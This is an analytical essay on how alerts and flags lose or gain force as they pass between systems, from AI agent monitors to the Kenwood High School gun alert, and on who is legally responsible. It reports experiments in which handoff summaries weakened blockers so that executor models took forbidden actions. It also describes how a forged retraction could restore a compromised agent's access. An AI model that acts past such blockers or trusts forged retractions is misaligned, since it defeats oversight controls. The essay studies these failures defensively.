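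The authorisation check takes less work than repairing every handoff, but it protects only the system that performs it. Another system that reads the same handoff without checking would face the original risk. The instruction to check may not account for all of the improvement, because in those runs the executor also saw the proposed action next to a list of safe alternatives.

These rates don't estimate how often ordinary handoffs fail, because the tasks were synthetic and Sun and colleagues designed most of the handoffs to put pressure on the blocker. They also told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let caveats stop it, so an executor that went ahead after reading "a formality" was partly following instructions. In a milder condition, a single light summary weakened a quarter of the blockers and led to no forbidden actions. But a handoff labelled "normal", which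 summarised the record twice, weakened all 48 blockers and led to forbidden actions in 54.2% of episodes.

Results also varied widely by model. GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action in 216 episodes, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro chose one in 58.3% of episodes when it reasoned before answering and in 43.1% when it didn't.

A blocker should stop an action, whereas the flag about agent 12 is meant to start one. The experiment therefore shows how a true warning can lose its force, but doesn't test whether a doubtful flag can come to be treated as more certain. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (2026), which classifies errors in systems that look up documents and reason about them in steps, calls this second problem a "confidence inflation cascade". Each step treats a low-confidence output from the previous step as a high-confidence one, so false certainty grows along the chain. Such a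 cascade could begin with confidence laundering, as Shi and colleagues describe it.

### Errors that later agents correct

Later systems can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three language models on ten general topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each model received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers split the answers into single factual claims and used reference facts and a language model judge to score each answer from 0 to 1 for unsupported or false content.

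In the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Jamshidi and colleagues also traced individual claims from one answer to the next. The next model corrected 35.2% of them, moved another 19.4% closer to the facts, repeated 21.3% as false claims, and made 7.3% worse. Models made claims worse more often at the first handoff (8.9%) than at the second (5.6%). The design included chains with planted false claims, but the paper doesn't report their results separately, so these percentages can't show what would happen to a deliberately inserted error.

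The fall in the average score is weaker evidence of correction than it looks. The average for first answers equals GPT-5.3's average, and the average for third answers equals LLaMA-3-70B's, so GPT-5.3 evidently always went first in the main runs and LLaMA always third. Much of the improvement could have come from ending with a model that makes fewer unsupported claims.

A smaller comparison that varied the order of the models helps separate the two explanations. GPT-5.3 scored 0.418 on average when it answered first, and between 0.326 and 0.338 when it answered third. It made fewer unsupported claims after reading other models' answers, so some of the correction seems to be real. But the order still mattered, since chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored higher than chains that ended with either of the other models.

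The later models also deleted 11.4% of the claims, and distorted or needlessly removed another 3.8% that had been correct. Factual accuracy fell slightly over the three-model chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. A single model that could consult retrieved documents scored 0.815, so on this measure, looking up outside evidence helped more than reading two other models' answers.

This matters for flags because a model can use its training to correct a claim about photosynthesis, but not a claim about whether an engineer asked agent 12 to copy a file. An acting system that receives only "agent 12, copying credentials" has nothing to compare the flag with, so it can reword or doubt the flag but can't correct it. The self-reviewing agents in the study by Tsegai and colleagues, which mostly looked up nothing new, had a similar difficulty.

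### Copied labels

When several systems copy one verdict, it can look better supported than it is. The antivirus company Kaspersky demonstrated this in 2010. It created 20 harmless files, deliberately labelled ten of them malicious, and repeatedly uploaded the files to VirusTotal, a website that scans a file with many vendors' products and shows each verdict. After ten days, as many as 14 other vendors were flagging the files that Kaspersky had mislabelled. Kaspersky acknowledged that some of those products had probably flagged the files independently, because they used aggressive general rules, but it concluded that copying explained some of the results.

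Each vendor had a sensible reason to copy. Antivirus companies receive more new files than their analysts can examine, and a competitor's flag is useful information if the competitor has a good record. But a person who saw 15 products flag the same file could easily count the flags as strong corroboration, even though a copied flag, like the forwarded credentials flag, doesn't change the odds.

Copying also makes an error harder to withdraw. If Kaspersky had removed its label, the other vendors' labels would have remained, because a vendor that copies a bare verdict has no link to the source. Kaspersky might then have looked like the only company whose product missed a known threat.

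Meta copied a mistaken label within its own systems, according to a 2022 ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest in which three officers beat a person lying on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta removed the post automatically because it matched an image in one of its matching banks, which are collections of images the company has decided to remove wherever they appear. A human reviewer had added the cartoon to the bank by mistake.

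The matching software correctly found that the post contained an image in the bank, and a second system that repeated the comparison would have confirmed the match. The error was in the cartoon's label, which the software applied to every copy. Of the users whose posts Meta removed, 215 appealed, and 98% of them won. But each successful appeal restored only that user's post. The cartoon stayed in the bank, where it could cause further removals, until the case reached the Oversight Board.

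Meta's reviewers therefore found the same error about 210 times without removing its cause. A successful appeal restored the post but did not change the label that had triggered its removal. The Board recommended that Meta reassess whether an image belongs in a bank when many users successfully appeal its removal. A company could apply the same rule to a monitor. If engineers repeatedly get agents' access restored after flags on one file, the company should check whether that file belongs on the list of secrets.

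### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, officials cancelled a false alarm within two minutes, but armed police still arrived in response to it 17 minutes later. The county's public schools use Omnilert, software that searches camera images for guns. Safety staff at the district's central office review each alert. If they validate it, they notify the police, and if they cancel it, nobody is supposed to do anything further. Principals and other staff receive the alerts and cancellations only for their information.

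On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside the school with friends after football practice and had been eating a bag of Doritos. Most of the times in this table come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), and the dispatch time comes from the students' legal complaint.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
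| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a county police officer who works on school safety review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because the school day is over |
| 7:21 p.m. | The police dispatch officers, according to the complaint |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

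The software raised the alert, but people relayed it at every later step. An Omnilert spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that the company's monitoring team had looked at the image and forwarded it because it closely resembled a gun (*Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*). The district's reviewers then reached the opposite conclusion, but the principal, the school resource officer and the precinct passed on the original alarm after that review had ended.

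Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the incident and found, according to The Baltimore Banner, that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened the link in the text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. She tried to contact safety staff. She noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police officers, who told her that they had cleared the school grounds. The inspector general's report suggests that she missed it earlier because someone zooming in on an image on a phone may overlook a new text message.

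The principal had the video as well as the flag, and three reviewers had taken no more than two minutes to decide that there was no gun. This is a problem for the view that a receiver should have the evidence before it acts, because the evidence was available throughout and people read it differently. The company's spokesman said that the object still looked like a gun to most people, while Allen, after police showed him the image, said that it looked like a bag of chips. In this case, the reviewers' verdict would have helped the principal more than a second look at the picture.

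The alert also changed as it was passed on. Omnilert had sent an image of a possible firearm for review, but by the time the first officer arrived, this had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The phone call to the precinct came from a police officer, so it probably seemed more reliable than an alert from a camera system that sends many false ones. But the call relayed the same observation, which the people responsible for checking it had already rejected.

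Four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal, the district's head of school safety and several police officers on 17 November 2026, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. Their allegations include unreasonable search, false arrest and negligence. They want damages and an order stopping the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. No court has ruled on the allegations.

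According to the complaint, the principal sent a screenshot from the alert to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. Officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the four teenagers to their knees and handcuffed and searched them. The complaint also says the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns, WMAR-2 News reported in *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*.

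The parties disagree about why the cancellation failed. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the principal had overridden it, and questioned whether she had the authority. According to the inspector general, she had not noticed it. If she overrode the cancellation, the district had a problem with who may act on an alert, but if she missed it, the problem was in how the cancellation reached her. Omnilert says that everyone who received the alert was also notified of the cancellation, and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

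CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* seems to place the cancellation after the police search. The district's timeline and the complaint both place it before anyone called the police, so the CBS wording is probably a mistake.

According to the complaint, the alert carried a confidence rating of 90%. But the inspector general said that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required a call to the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* describes the rest as false positives, though some may have correctly detected a gun that needed no police response, such as an officer's own weapon. Even so, if the 90% was meant as the probability of a real threat, a receiver who took it literally would have been badly misled.

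### Calling a flag back

The cancellation at Kenwood reached the people who had received the alert, but each of them had to notice it. Suppose each recipient has a 5% chance of overlooking a cancellation, independently of the others. The chance that at least one overlooks it is then 14% with three recipients and 54% with 15. The chance of a wrongful police response is lower, because most people who overlook a cancellation will do nothing. But each additional person who might act on the alert makes a mistake more likely.

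More recipients can also help if they can correct the alert. Three people reviewed the Kenwood image together, and any of them could have pointed out a gun that the others had missed. The extra recipients at the school and in the police couldn't cancel the alert for everyone else, but any of them could start a response with a phone call. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts.

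Limiting who may act could work as well as limiting who is told. Only the central safety office was supposed to notify the police. But the district's spokeswoman at first said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, and only later explained that administrators were expected to work with central office staff. Software can enforce such a limit more strictly than a policy can. The access system could accept revocation instructions from only one source and ignore the same words in a summary from the ticketing agent.

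Copies of an alert are especially hard to retract. Omnilert could notify the 15 people on its list, but a screenshot or phone call that passed the alert on would not update when the original changed. Ten of the people on the list worked for the county police, and if Omnilert's statement is right, the police department had received the cancellation before its officers set out, but the officers who went to the school evidently didn't know about it. According to WMAR-2 News, the inspector general warned that the district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved.

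The receiver can reduce this problem by checking a flag's status immediately before acting, rather than relying on having noticed an earlier message. At 7:21 p.m., a check would have shown that the alert had been cancelled 15 minutes earlier. However, the dispatcher would have needed to know that the report came from an Omnilert alert, and which one. The record also has to be up to date. Police in Alabama once arrested a man on a warrant that a neighbouring county had recalled five months earlier, because that county's database still listed it as active. A status check on the Colombian cartoon would likewise have confirmed that it belonged in Meta's bank.

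Even rare failures to call back a false alarm matter when false alarms are frequent. The students' lawyer claims that Omnilert produces 12 false positives a day in Baltimore County. At that rate, if one in a thousand led to a police response despite a cancellation, it would happen about four times a year.

For an automated receiver, a retraction usually arrives too late to prevent the action. The officials at Kenwood were fast, but a system that responded to alerts within a second would have called the police at 7:04 p.m., before the district's staff had reviewed the image. If a retraction came two minutes later, the system would have had to recall the officers. Similarly, if the monitor withdraws its flag on agent 12 after the access system has acted, the access system has to restore the agent's permissions and notify any other system that acted because of the revocation. Otherwise, the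 effects of the error remain after the flag is withdrawn, much as the cartoon remained in Meta's bank after users won their appeals.

A retraction can be wrong. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, a handoff that described a missing approval as "a formality" in effect withdrew the blocker, although nobody with authority had approved anything. An attacker could use a convincing retraction to restore a compromised agent's access, which might do more harm than a false alarm. The receiver therefore needs to confirm that a retraction comes from someone entitled to withdraw the flag, and for a serious threat it may also need evidence of what changed. For example, the engineer's request in agent 12's transcript would be a good reason to restore access, but a summary describing the copied password as routine would not be enough.

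## Who answers for an action taken on another system's flag

Restoring agent 12's access after a mistaken revocation leaves open who should pay for the delay. Suppose the company bought its monitor from a vendor, and its own security team runs the access system. A consultant connected the monitor to the access system and wrote the rule that any credentials flag revokes access. An engineer had asked for the copy, and the revocation delayed a software release, which cost $10,000.

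Each party has a plausible defence. The vendor can point out that agent 12 did copy a credential, so the flag was true, and that the vendor never recommended revocation. The security team can reply that the access system followed its rule and never received the transcript. The consultant can argue that the rule followed the vendor's manual and the security team's instructions. The transcript, the settings and the manual could show which defence holds.

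| What the records show | Who was best placed to prevent the mistake |
|---|---|
| The request was in the text the monitor read | The vendor, whose monitor overlooked it |
| The request came earlier, and the consultant had limited the monitor to the last 40 commands | The consultant |
| The manual told customers to review flags before revoking access, and the security team approved the rule anyway | The security team |
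| The transcript contains no request, because the engineer made it by phone | Possibly the security team, which could have asked her |

If nobody kept the transcript, the parties can't tell whether the monitor overlooked the request or never had access to it, so each can choose the explanation that favors it. A vendor that holds the only copy and suspects that its monitor overlooked the request has a reason to let the copy expire, unless a contract or law counts the missing transcript against it.

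A company that owns the whole pipeline can order its teams to keep the records and divide the cost however it likes. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that this kind of control ends where AI agents interact across organisations. Some failures then arise between agents, outside any single organisation's controls. The company in the example can't order its vendor to keep a transcript, so it depends on what the contract or the law requires.

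### The downstream principle

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, would hold the receiver of the flag responsible. His argument comes from Promise Theory, which describes cooperation between independent parts of a system. Each part can make promises only about its own behaviour. A monitor can promise to raise flags under certain conditions, but it can't promise that another system will revoke access. The receiver can ignore the flag, act on part of it or get a second opinion. Under what Burgess calls the Downstream Principle, whoever accepts an output and acts on it is responsible for that choice.

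He applies this to AI agents that take instructions from a separate language model. The model is responsible for accepting a prompt and responding to it. The agent's integrator is responsible for accepting the reply and acting on it, however inappropriate the reply, and the agent's owner has ultimate responsibility. The agent has to reject any false results a tool returns. For agent 12, the security team would answer for the revocation because its system acted on the flag.

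Under this principle, someone is responsible even when nobody can reconstruct why the monitor raised the flag. The party that chose the action also bears the consequences. The vendor doesn't know whether a customer will respond to a flag with a five-minute pause or a revocation, or how much harm either would do. A security team that has to answer for mistaken revocations has a good reason to ask for the transcript first.

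Burgess still holds providers responsible for serious bugs and for failing to make their best effort to keep advertised promises, and he allows that negligence by either side can shift the blame. He also expects many cases to have no single culprit. If the vendor advertised a false-positive rate of 1% and the real rate was 10%, the security team could claim that the vendor broke a promise. But to prove it, the team would need records of many flags, and the vendor may hold most of them.

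The principle is a claim about causes, and it takes a further argument to show who should be held responsible. A patient is free not to take a medicine, but a pharmacist who mislabels the bottle is still to blame for the poisoning. The freedom to refuse a flag is also little use to a receiving system that can't tell good flags from bad ones.

### The case for holding the flagger responsible

The monitor's owner chooses the threshold, usually holds the evidence and can correct a faulty rule for every customer. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever can avoid accidents most cheaply should bear their cost. Suppose 200 companies use the vendor's monitor, and one faulty rule causes each company one wrongful revocation a month, at a cost of $10,000. Together they lose $2 million a month, but no single customer would spend more than $10,000 a month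 on prevention. The vendor might be able to correct the rule for a one-time cost of $50,000.

Under the downstream principle, the vendor would have little reason to do so unless customers complained or left. Customers who receive only flags without evidence may not realise they share a problem, since each sees one unexplained mistake a month.

If the vendor had to pay for every mistaken action, it would be insuring its customers' choices. It might raise its threshold until the monitor missed many thefts, or stop selling to companies that revoke access automatically. It seems fairer for the vendor to answer for its advertised error rate and for keeping the evidence, and for the security team to answer for revoking access when a pause would have been enough. That division works only if someone can establish afterwards which of the two was at fault.

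### When a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit information company, defended itself much as the vendor does in the example. It calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends this score to lenders. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company to disclose the data it held about her and erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

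The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 prohibits, in principle, any decision about a person that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing the score was itself such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

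The CJEU adopted a broad meaning of "decision" partly because a narrow one could leave the applicant without an explanation of her score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have made no decision and would not have to explain the score. The bank might owe her an explanation but could not give one, since it generally doesn't have the information.

SCHUFA may therefore produce such scores only under one of Article 22's exceptions. These cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. According to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the German court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. The ruling doesn't exempt the banks, whose refusals may also be automated decisions.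 It also doesn't decide who must compensate an applicant for a wrong score.

Applied to flags, the ruling has the odd effect that a sender's legal duties can depend on what the receiver does. The same score could be a decision when it goes to a bank that almost always follows it, but not when it goes to one that treats it as a minor factor. The owner of a monitor that flags people would therefore have to ask its customers how they use the flags. A system that suspends an account on every flag relies entirely on the monitor.

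Article 22 protects people, so it does not cover revoking agent 12's access. If the same monitor flagged the engineer and the access system locked her out of her work for a week, she would have a plausible claim. A five-minute pause probably wouldn't affect her significantly enough to support one.

### What the affected person can demand

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns what a company has to explain once a score counts as a decision. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, although it had told the operator the opposite.

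The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how, so that she can give her side and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because most people could not follow them. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

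By that standard, a confidence figure of 0.9 would be a poor explanation for the locked-out engineer. It would be more useful to tell her that the monitor flagged her for copying a file on the list of secrets to a folder outside the project, and that it would not have done so if the folder had been the company's vault. She could then show that someone had asked her to make the copy. The company could give this explanation only if it had recorded the rule and the event, or could get that record from the vendor.

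Trade secrets do not remove the duty. An expert appointed by the Austrian court that referred the case thought CK needed the formula, the value given to each factor and, to check these, a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, which could include other people's data. The CJEU held that a company that considers information protected must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the affected person may see. A monitor's owner who keeps its detection rules secret from attackers could do the same. The owner would not have to send the rules with every flag, but would have to give them to someone with the power to check them.

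The EU may still amend Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing it as part of a package to simplify digital rules. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, argued that the proposal would loosen the necessity test, so that a company could justify an automated decision simply by having built its service around automation. She works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), which campaigns against the changes. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text from the member states appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22.

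The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The summary in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* includes several GDPR changes but none to Article 22. Talks with the European Parliament will begin once it has agreed its own position, so the text that the CJEU interpreted still applies.

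### Police bulletins without the grounds

US courts have long dealt with flags passed from one person to another without the evidence behind them. A police department may broadcast that a suspect is wanted, and an officer elsewhere may make the arrest knowing nothing about the case.

In *Whiteley v. Warden* (1971), a Wyoming sheriff obtained an arrest warrant for two men he suspected of a burglary. His written complaint named the men and the crime but gave the judge no grounds for the suspicion. An officer in another town arrested them based on a police radio bulletin. The US Supreme Court accepted that officers may assume colleagues who ask for help have proper grounds. But it held the arrest unlawful because the sheriff had given the judge no such grounds, and passing the request to another officer could not make up for that.

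In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a brief stop. Police in a Cincinnati suburb issued a flyer about Thomas Hensley after an informant linked him to an armed robbery. Officers in Kentucky stopped his car because of the flyer, without knowing what the informant had said. The Court unanimously upheld the stop because the department that issued the flyer had reasonable suspicion. If it had not, the stop would have been unlawful, although the officers who made it might have had a good-faith defence if Hensley had sued them.

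So the bulletin doesn't have to include the evidence, but the department must have that evidence when it issues the bulletin, and prosecutors must be able to show it to a court later. Under *Hensley*, a stop also may not be significantly more intrusive than the issuing department's own evidence would have allowed. Evidence that justifies only a short stop doesn't justify an arrest by another department. Similarly, evidence that supports only a pause of agent 12 doesn't support a revocation by another system.

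In *Herring v. United States* (2009), a clerk in a neighbouring county told an Alabama officer that her database showed an active warrant for Bennie Herring. The officer asked her to fax a copy. She couldn't find the warrant and learned that a court had recalled it. She warned the officer within 10 to 15 minutes, but he had already arrested Herring and found methamphetamine and a pistol.

The Supreme Court assumed that the arrest was unlawful but voted five to four to let prosecutors use what the officer had found. The majority considered the failure to update the database isolated negligence, too remote from the arrest to justify excluding the evidence. It would have favored exclusion if the police had been reckless in maintaining the database or had knowingly made false entries. Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent that excluding evidence gives the police a reason to keep accurate records.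 Similarly, a vendor has little reason to remove a withdrawn flag from its database if it loses nothing by leaving it there.

The comparison with machines has limits. In these cases, courts decide when the state may use evidence against a defendant, not which of two companies should bear a loss. The courts also assume that somebody in the issuing department looked at the facts and formed a suspicion, and that a lawyer can question that person in court. A monitor's owner may have a transcript that nobody has read and a score that nobody can explain. An officer who stops a car can also talk to the driver and notice that something is wrong, while an access system with a fixed rule just revokes access.

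*Herring* excuses an isolated error, but the majority's reasoning gives much less support for excusing repeated errors, such as those a monitor makes because its list of secrets contains a mistaken entry.

### Files that nobody has opened

The rule for bulletins presumes that the issuer has examined the evidence. US appeals courts disagree about what police may do when a company's software has flagged a file and no employee has opened it. The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, not by private companies. Under the private search doctrine, police may repeat a private party's search but need a warrant to go beyond it.

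In *United States v. Miller* (2020), Google's software matched the hashes of two files in a Gmail account to those of known images of child sexual abuse. Google reported the files to NCMEC, which passed the report to police in Kentucky, where a detective opened the files without a warrant. The Sixth Circuit upheld this because a Google employee had once viewed images with those hashes, and the match made it virtually certain that the detective would see the same images. The Fifth Circuit had ruled similarly in *United States v. Reddick* (2018).

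The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), which also began with a report from Google. No Google employee had opened Luke Wilson's four files, and the report labelled them only with a general category of content. An agent opened the files, learned exactly what they showed, and used this to obtain further warrants. The court held that the agent's search had gone beyond Google's. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit agreed that police need a warrant in this situation, but it allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. The Supreme Court had not resolved the disagreement when the Second Circuit ruled.

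The courts disagree about whether a hash match can substitute for an employee's inspection of the defendant's own file. The Sixth Circuit counted an employee's inspection of one copy as an inspection of every file with the same hash, but the Ninth and Second Circuits did not accept inspection of someone else's copy as inspection of the defendant's file. Their objection doesn't depend on doubts about the technology, and a reliable match can help police obtain a warrant.

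These rulings complicate the view that a receiver must have the evidence before it acts, because the disputed action is looking at the evidence. In the Ninth and Second Circuits, a flag alone may justify asking a judge for permission to open the file, but not opening it without that permission. A company that reads an employee's private messages to check a flag intrudes on her privacy in a similar way, although US constitutional law wouldn't prevent a private employer from doing so.

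### Evidence that must exist and evidence that must travel

The bulletin cases and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* both allow a flag to arrive without its evidence, as long as somebody can produce the grounds later. The EU's AI Act mostly takes the same approach. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including those that score people's creditworthiness or monitor employees' behaviour at work. It exempts AI that detects financial fraud from the credit-scoring category. A monitor that only examines the commands of AI agents would probably not be high-risk, but one that evaluated the engineers directing those agents might be.

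A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Its provider, usually the company that developed it, and its deployer, the organisation that uses it, must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. But for most systems, the Act doesn't list what a log must contain. A log could record that the monitor raised a flag at 14:07 without including the transcript behind it.

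The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems by people who can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. A supervisor who receives only "agent 12, copying credentials" could disregard the flag but would struggle to interpret it. Providers must give deployers instructions for interpreting the output, but general instructions can't replace evidence about a particular case.

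For remote biometric identification, such as picking a suspect's face out of a crowd, the Act comes close to requiring the evidence to accompany the flag. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. The logs must also record the database the system searched, the input that led to the match and the people who verified it.

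Someone significantly affected by a high-risk system can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies against the organisation that acts, whereas SCHUFA had to answer as the organisation that produced the score. A deployer that receives only a score can explain the role it played in the decision, but must ask the provider what the score was based on.

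The Act also gives the provider's duties to a company that changes an AI system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. If the consultant who connected the systems turned a monitor for software agents into one that evaluated employees, the consultant or its client could become legally responsible as the provider, even though neither had built the monitor.

The logging and oversight duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU delayed them in an amendment adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* reported in April that Parliament and the member states both supported these dates.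 The right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

A duty to keep records doesn't settle who loses when the records are missing. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets a court order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. Under the GDPR, if several organisations are responsible for damage from the same processing of personal data, each is liable for the whole amount and can then recover a share from the others, so the injured person doesn't have to work out which of them was at fault. However, a court might treat a monitor's scoring and a receiver's suspension as separate processing.

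Neither law would help the company whose release was delayed by agent 12's revocation, because both protect people rather than businesses. The company would have to rely on its contract with the vendor, which could require the vendor to keep each flagged transcript for six months and to bear the loss from a mistaken revocation if it can't produce the transcript. The contract would also need a deletion date, because the transcripts may contain customers' personal data, which the GDPR doesn't allow companies to keep for longer than they need it.

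## What an alert can carry, and what to do when part of it is missing

The access system can't use a transcript that the vendor keeps for six months unless the alert includes the transcript's location. An alert can also include what the monitor found, how it found it and how long the receiver should rely on the finding.

### A complete alert about agent 12

In the invented example, the monitor sent four words, "agent 12, copying credentials". A complete alert about the same event could have 12 fields.

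| Field | Entry for agent 12 | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Flag 2207, event 9913 | Counting a forwarded copy as a second finding |
| Claim | Copied a file on the list of secrets to a folder outside the project | Reading a report of copying as a report of theft |
| Subject | Agent 12, session 4471, customer database password | Acting against the wrong agent or session |
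| Monitor and version | Credentials monitor 3.2 | Applying error rates measured on another version |
| Rule or threshold | Exact match with the list of secrets | Treating weak and strong matches alike |
| Time and expiry | Copied at 14:07, sent at 14:08, expires at 14:38 | Acting on a danger that has passed |
| Confidence and its basis | 55% that the copy was a theft, from 60 thefts among 110 reviewed strong matches in this company's sessions | Relying on error rates from another company's sessions |
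| Raw record | Address and hash of the transcript, which the vendor keeps for six months | Finding the evidence gone or altered |
| Sources relied on | The full session transcript and the list of secrets, but no chat messages or phone calls | Assuming that the monitor looked everywhere for a request |
| Action requested | Pause for five minutes, with no revocation until someone has read the transcript | Turning a pause into a revocation |
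| Responsible owner | The vendor for the rule, the security team for the action | Having nobody to question or to correct the rule |
| Retractions | An address for checking the flag's status, and the key that signs retractions | Acting on a withdrawn flag or believing a forged withdrawal |

The confidence entry gives counts so that the receiver can work out how reliable the figure is. With 60 thefts among 110 matches, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 45% to 64%. The entry also specifies that the figure is for theft, not for the copying.

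An expiry time limits how long an old flag can cause trouble, but the danger it warns of may end sooner. If the engineer changes the password at 14:10, the flag remains valid until 14:38 unless the access system checks the company's vault.

The requested action includes an explicit condition for going further because Sun and colleagues found that such conditions are easily weakened in a handoff. The security team may still choose a different action, since the vendor doesn't know what a pause or a revocation would disrupt.

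A faulty monitor can fill in all 12 fields as neatly as a good one. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that a checkable claim about an agent must include who writes each record, because the agent and the team that runs it may write them all. The file server's log of the copy would therefore be more useful to the receiver than a thirteenth field from the monitor.

### Copy, reference or signed statement

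The raw-record field holds a reference, which the receiver can open if it has permission. The monitor could instead copy the transcript into the alert, or send a signed statement that a person or program ran a named check on the transcript.

| | Copy in the alert | Reference | Signed statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | None once the alert arrives | Usually seconds, but longer if someone has to grant access | None once the alert arrives, though the check itself takes time |
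| Storage | One copy per recipient | One copy, with the owner | Very little |
| Privacy | Every recipient holds the password and any customer data | The owner can limit and log access | The recipient sees neither |
| Exposure to attack | Text planted in the transcript reaches every recipient | The same text reaches anyone who opens the record, and an attacker may block access to it | Little planted text gets through, but a stolen key or a faulty check can mislead the recipient |

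A copy is the safest choice if the monitor might go offline or its owner might delete the record. Storage is rarely a problem. If transcripts average 2 megabytes, the credentials monitor's 1,094 flags per 100,000 events would fill about 2.2 gigabytes per recipient. But sending copies to 15 recipients would create 15 more places where someone could steal the password.

A reference avoids this, but by the time the receiver looks up the transcript, it may no longer exist or someone may have changed it. To make changes detectable, the monitor computes a hash of the transcript before sending the flag and includes it in the alert. A receiver that later opens the transcript computes the hash again, and if anyone has altered even one character, the two hashes will differ.

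Removing the password from the transcript changes the hash, which makes redaction harder. The monitor can avoid this problem by hashing each line separately and then hashing the list of results. The company can later delete the line with the password and keep only its hash, and a reviewer can still confirm the other lines. The monitor should add a random value to each line before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could recover a short password by hashing guesses until one matched.

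A signed statement that someone has checked the evidence is useful when the receiver isn't allowed to see that evidence, as with private messages. The statement should describe the check exactly. "Verified" is almost useless. "A program searched all 412 lines of the session for the word 'password' and found no request" is much better, because the receiver can tell that the search would have missed requests that don't use that word. If the check involved a judgment, such as whether a message counts as permission, the receiver has to trust whoever made that judgment.

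An alert can combine copied evidence, a reference to the evidence and a signed result. For agent 12, the monitor could copy in the single command that triggered the flag (without the password), refer to the transcript, and attach the signed result of the search. If the vendor's server then failed, the access system would still have the command and the search result.

### What an existing format provides

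STIX 2.1, a standard format for exchanging information about cyber threats, has places for many of these fields. The standards body OASIS (2021) approved it in June 2021. The closest thing in STIX to a flag is an indicator, which gives software a pattern to look for, such as the hash of a malicious file. In a corrected draft from OASIS (2025), every indicator must have an identifier, creation and modification times, the pattern, its language and a date from which it is valid, but much of what a receiver needs to judge the indicator is optional.

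| Information | In a STIX 2.1 indicator | If the sender leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Optional reference to the creator | The source is undefined, and the creator may want to stay anonymous |
| Confidence | Optional number from 0 to 100 | The confidence is unspecified |
| Expiry | Optional end date | The indicator has no end date |
| Evidence | Optional "based-on" link to observed data | The receiver can't trace the indicator to an observation |
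| Retraction | Optional "revoked" marker | The indicator counts as not revoked |

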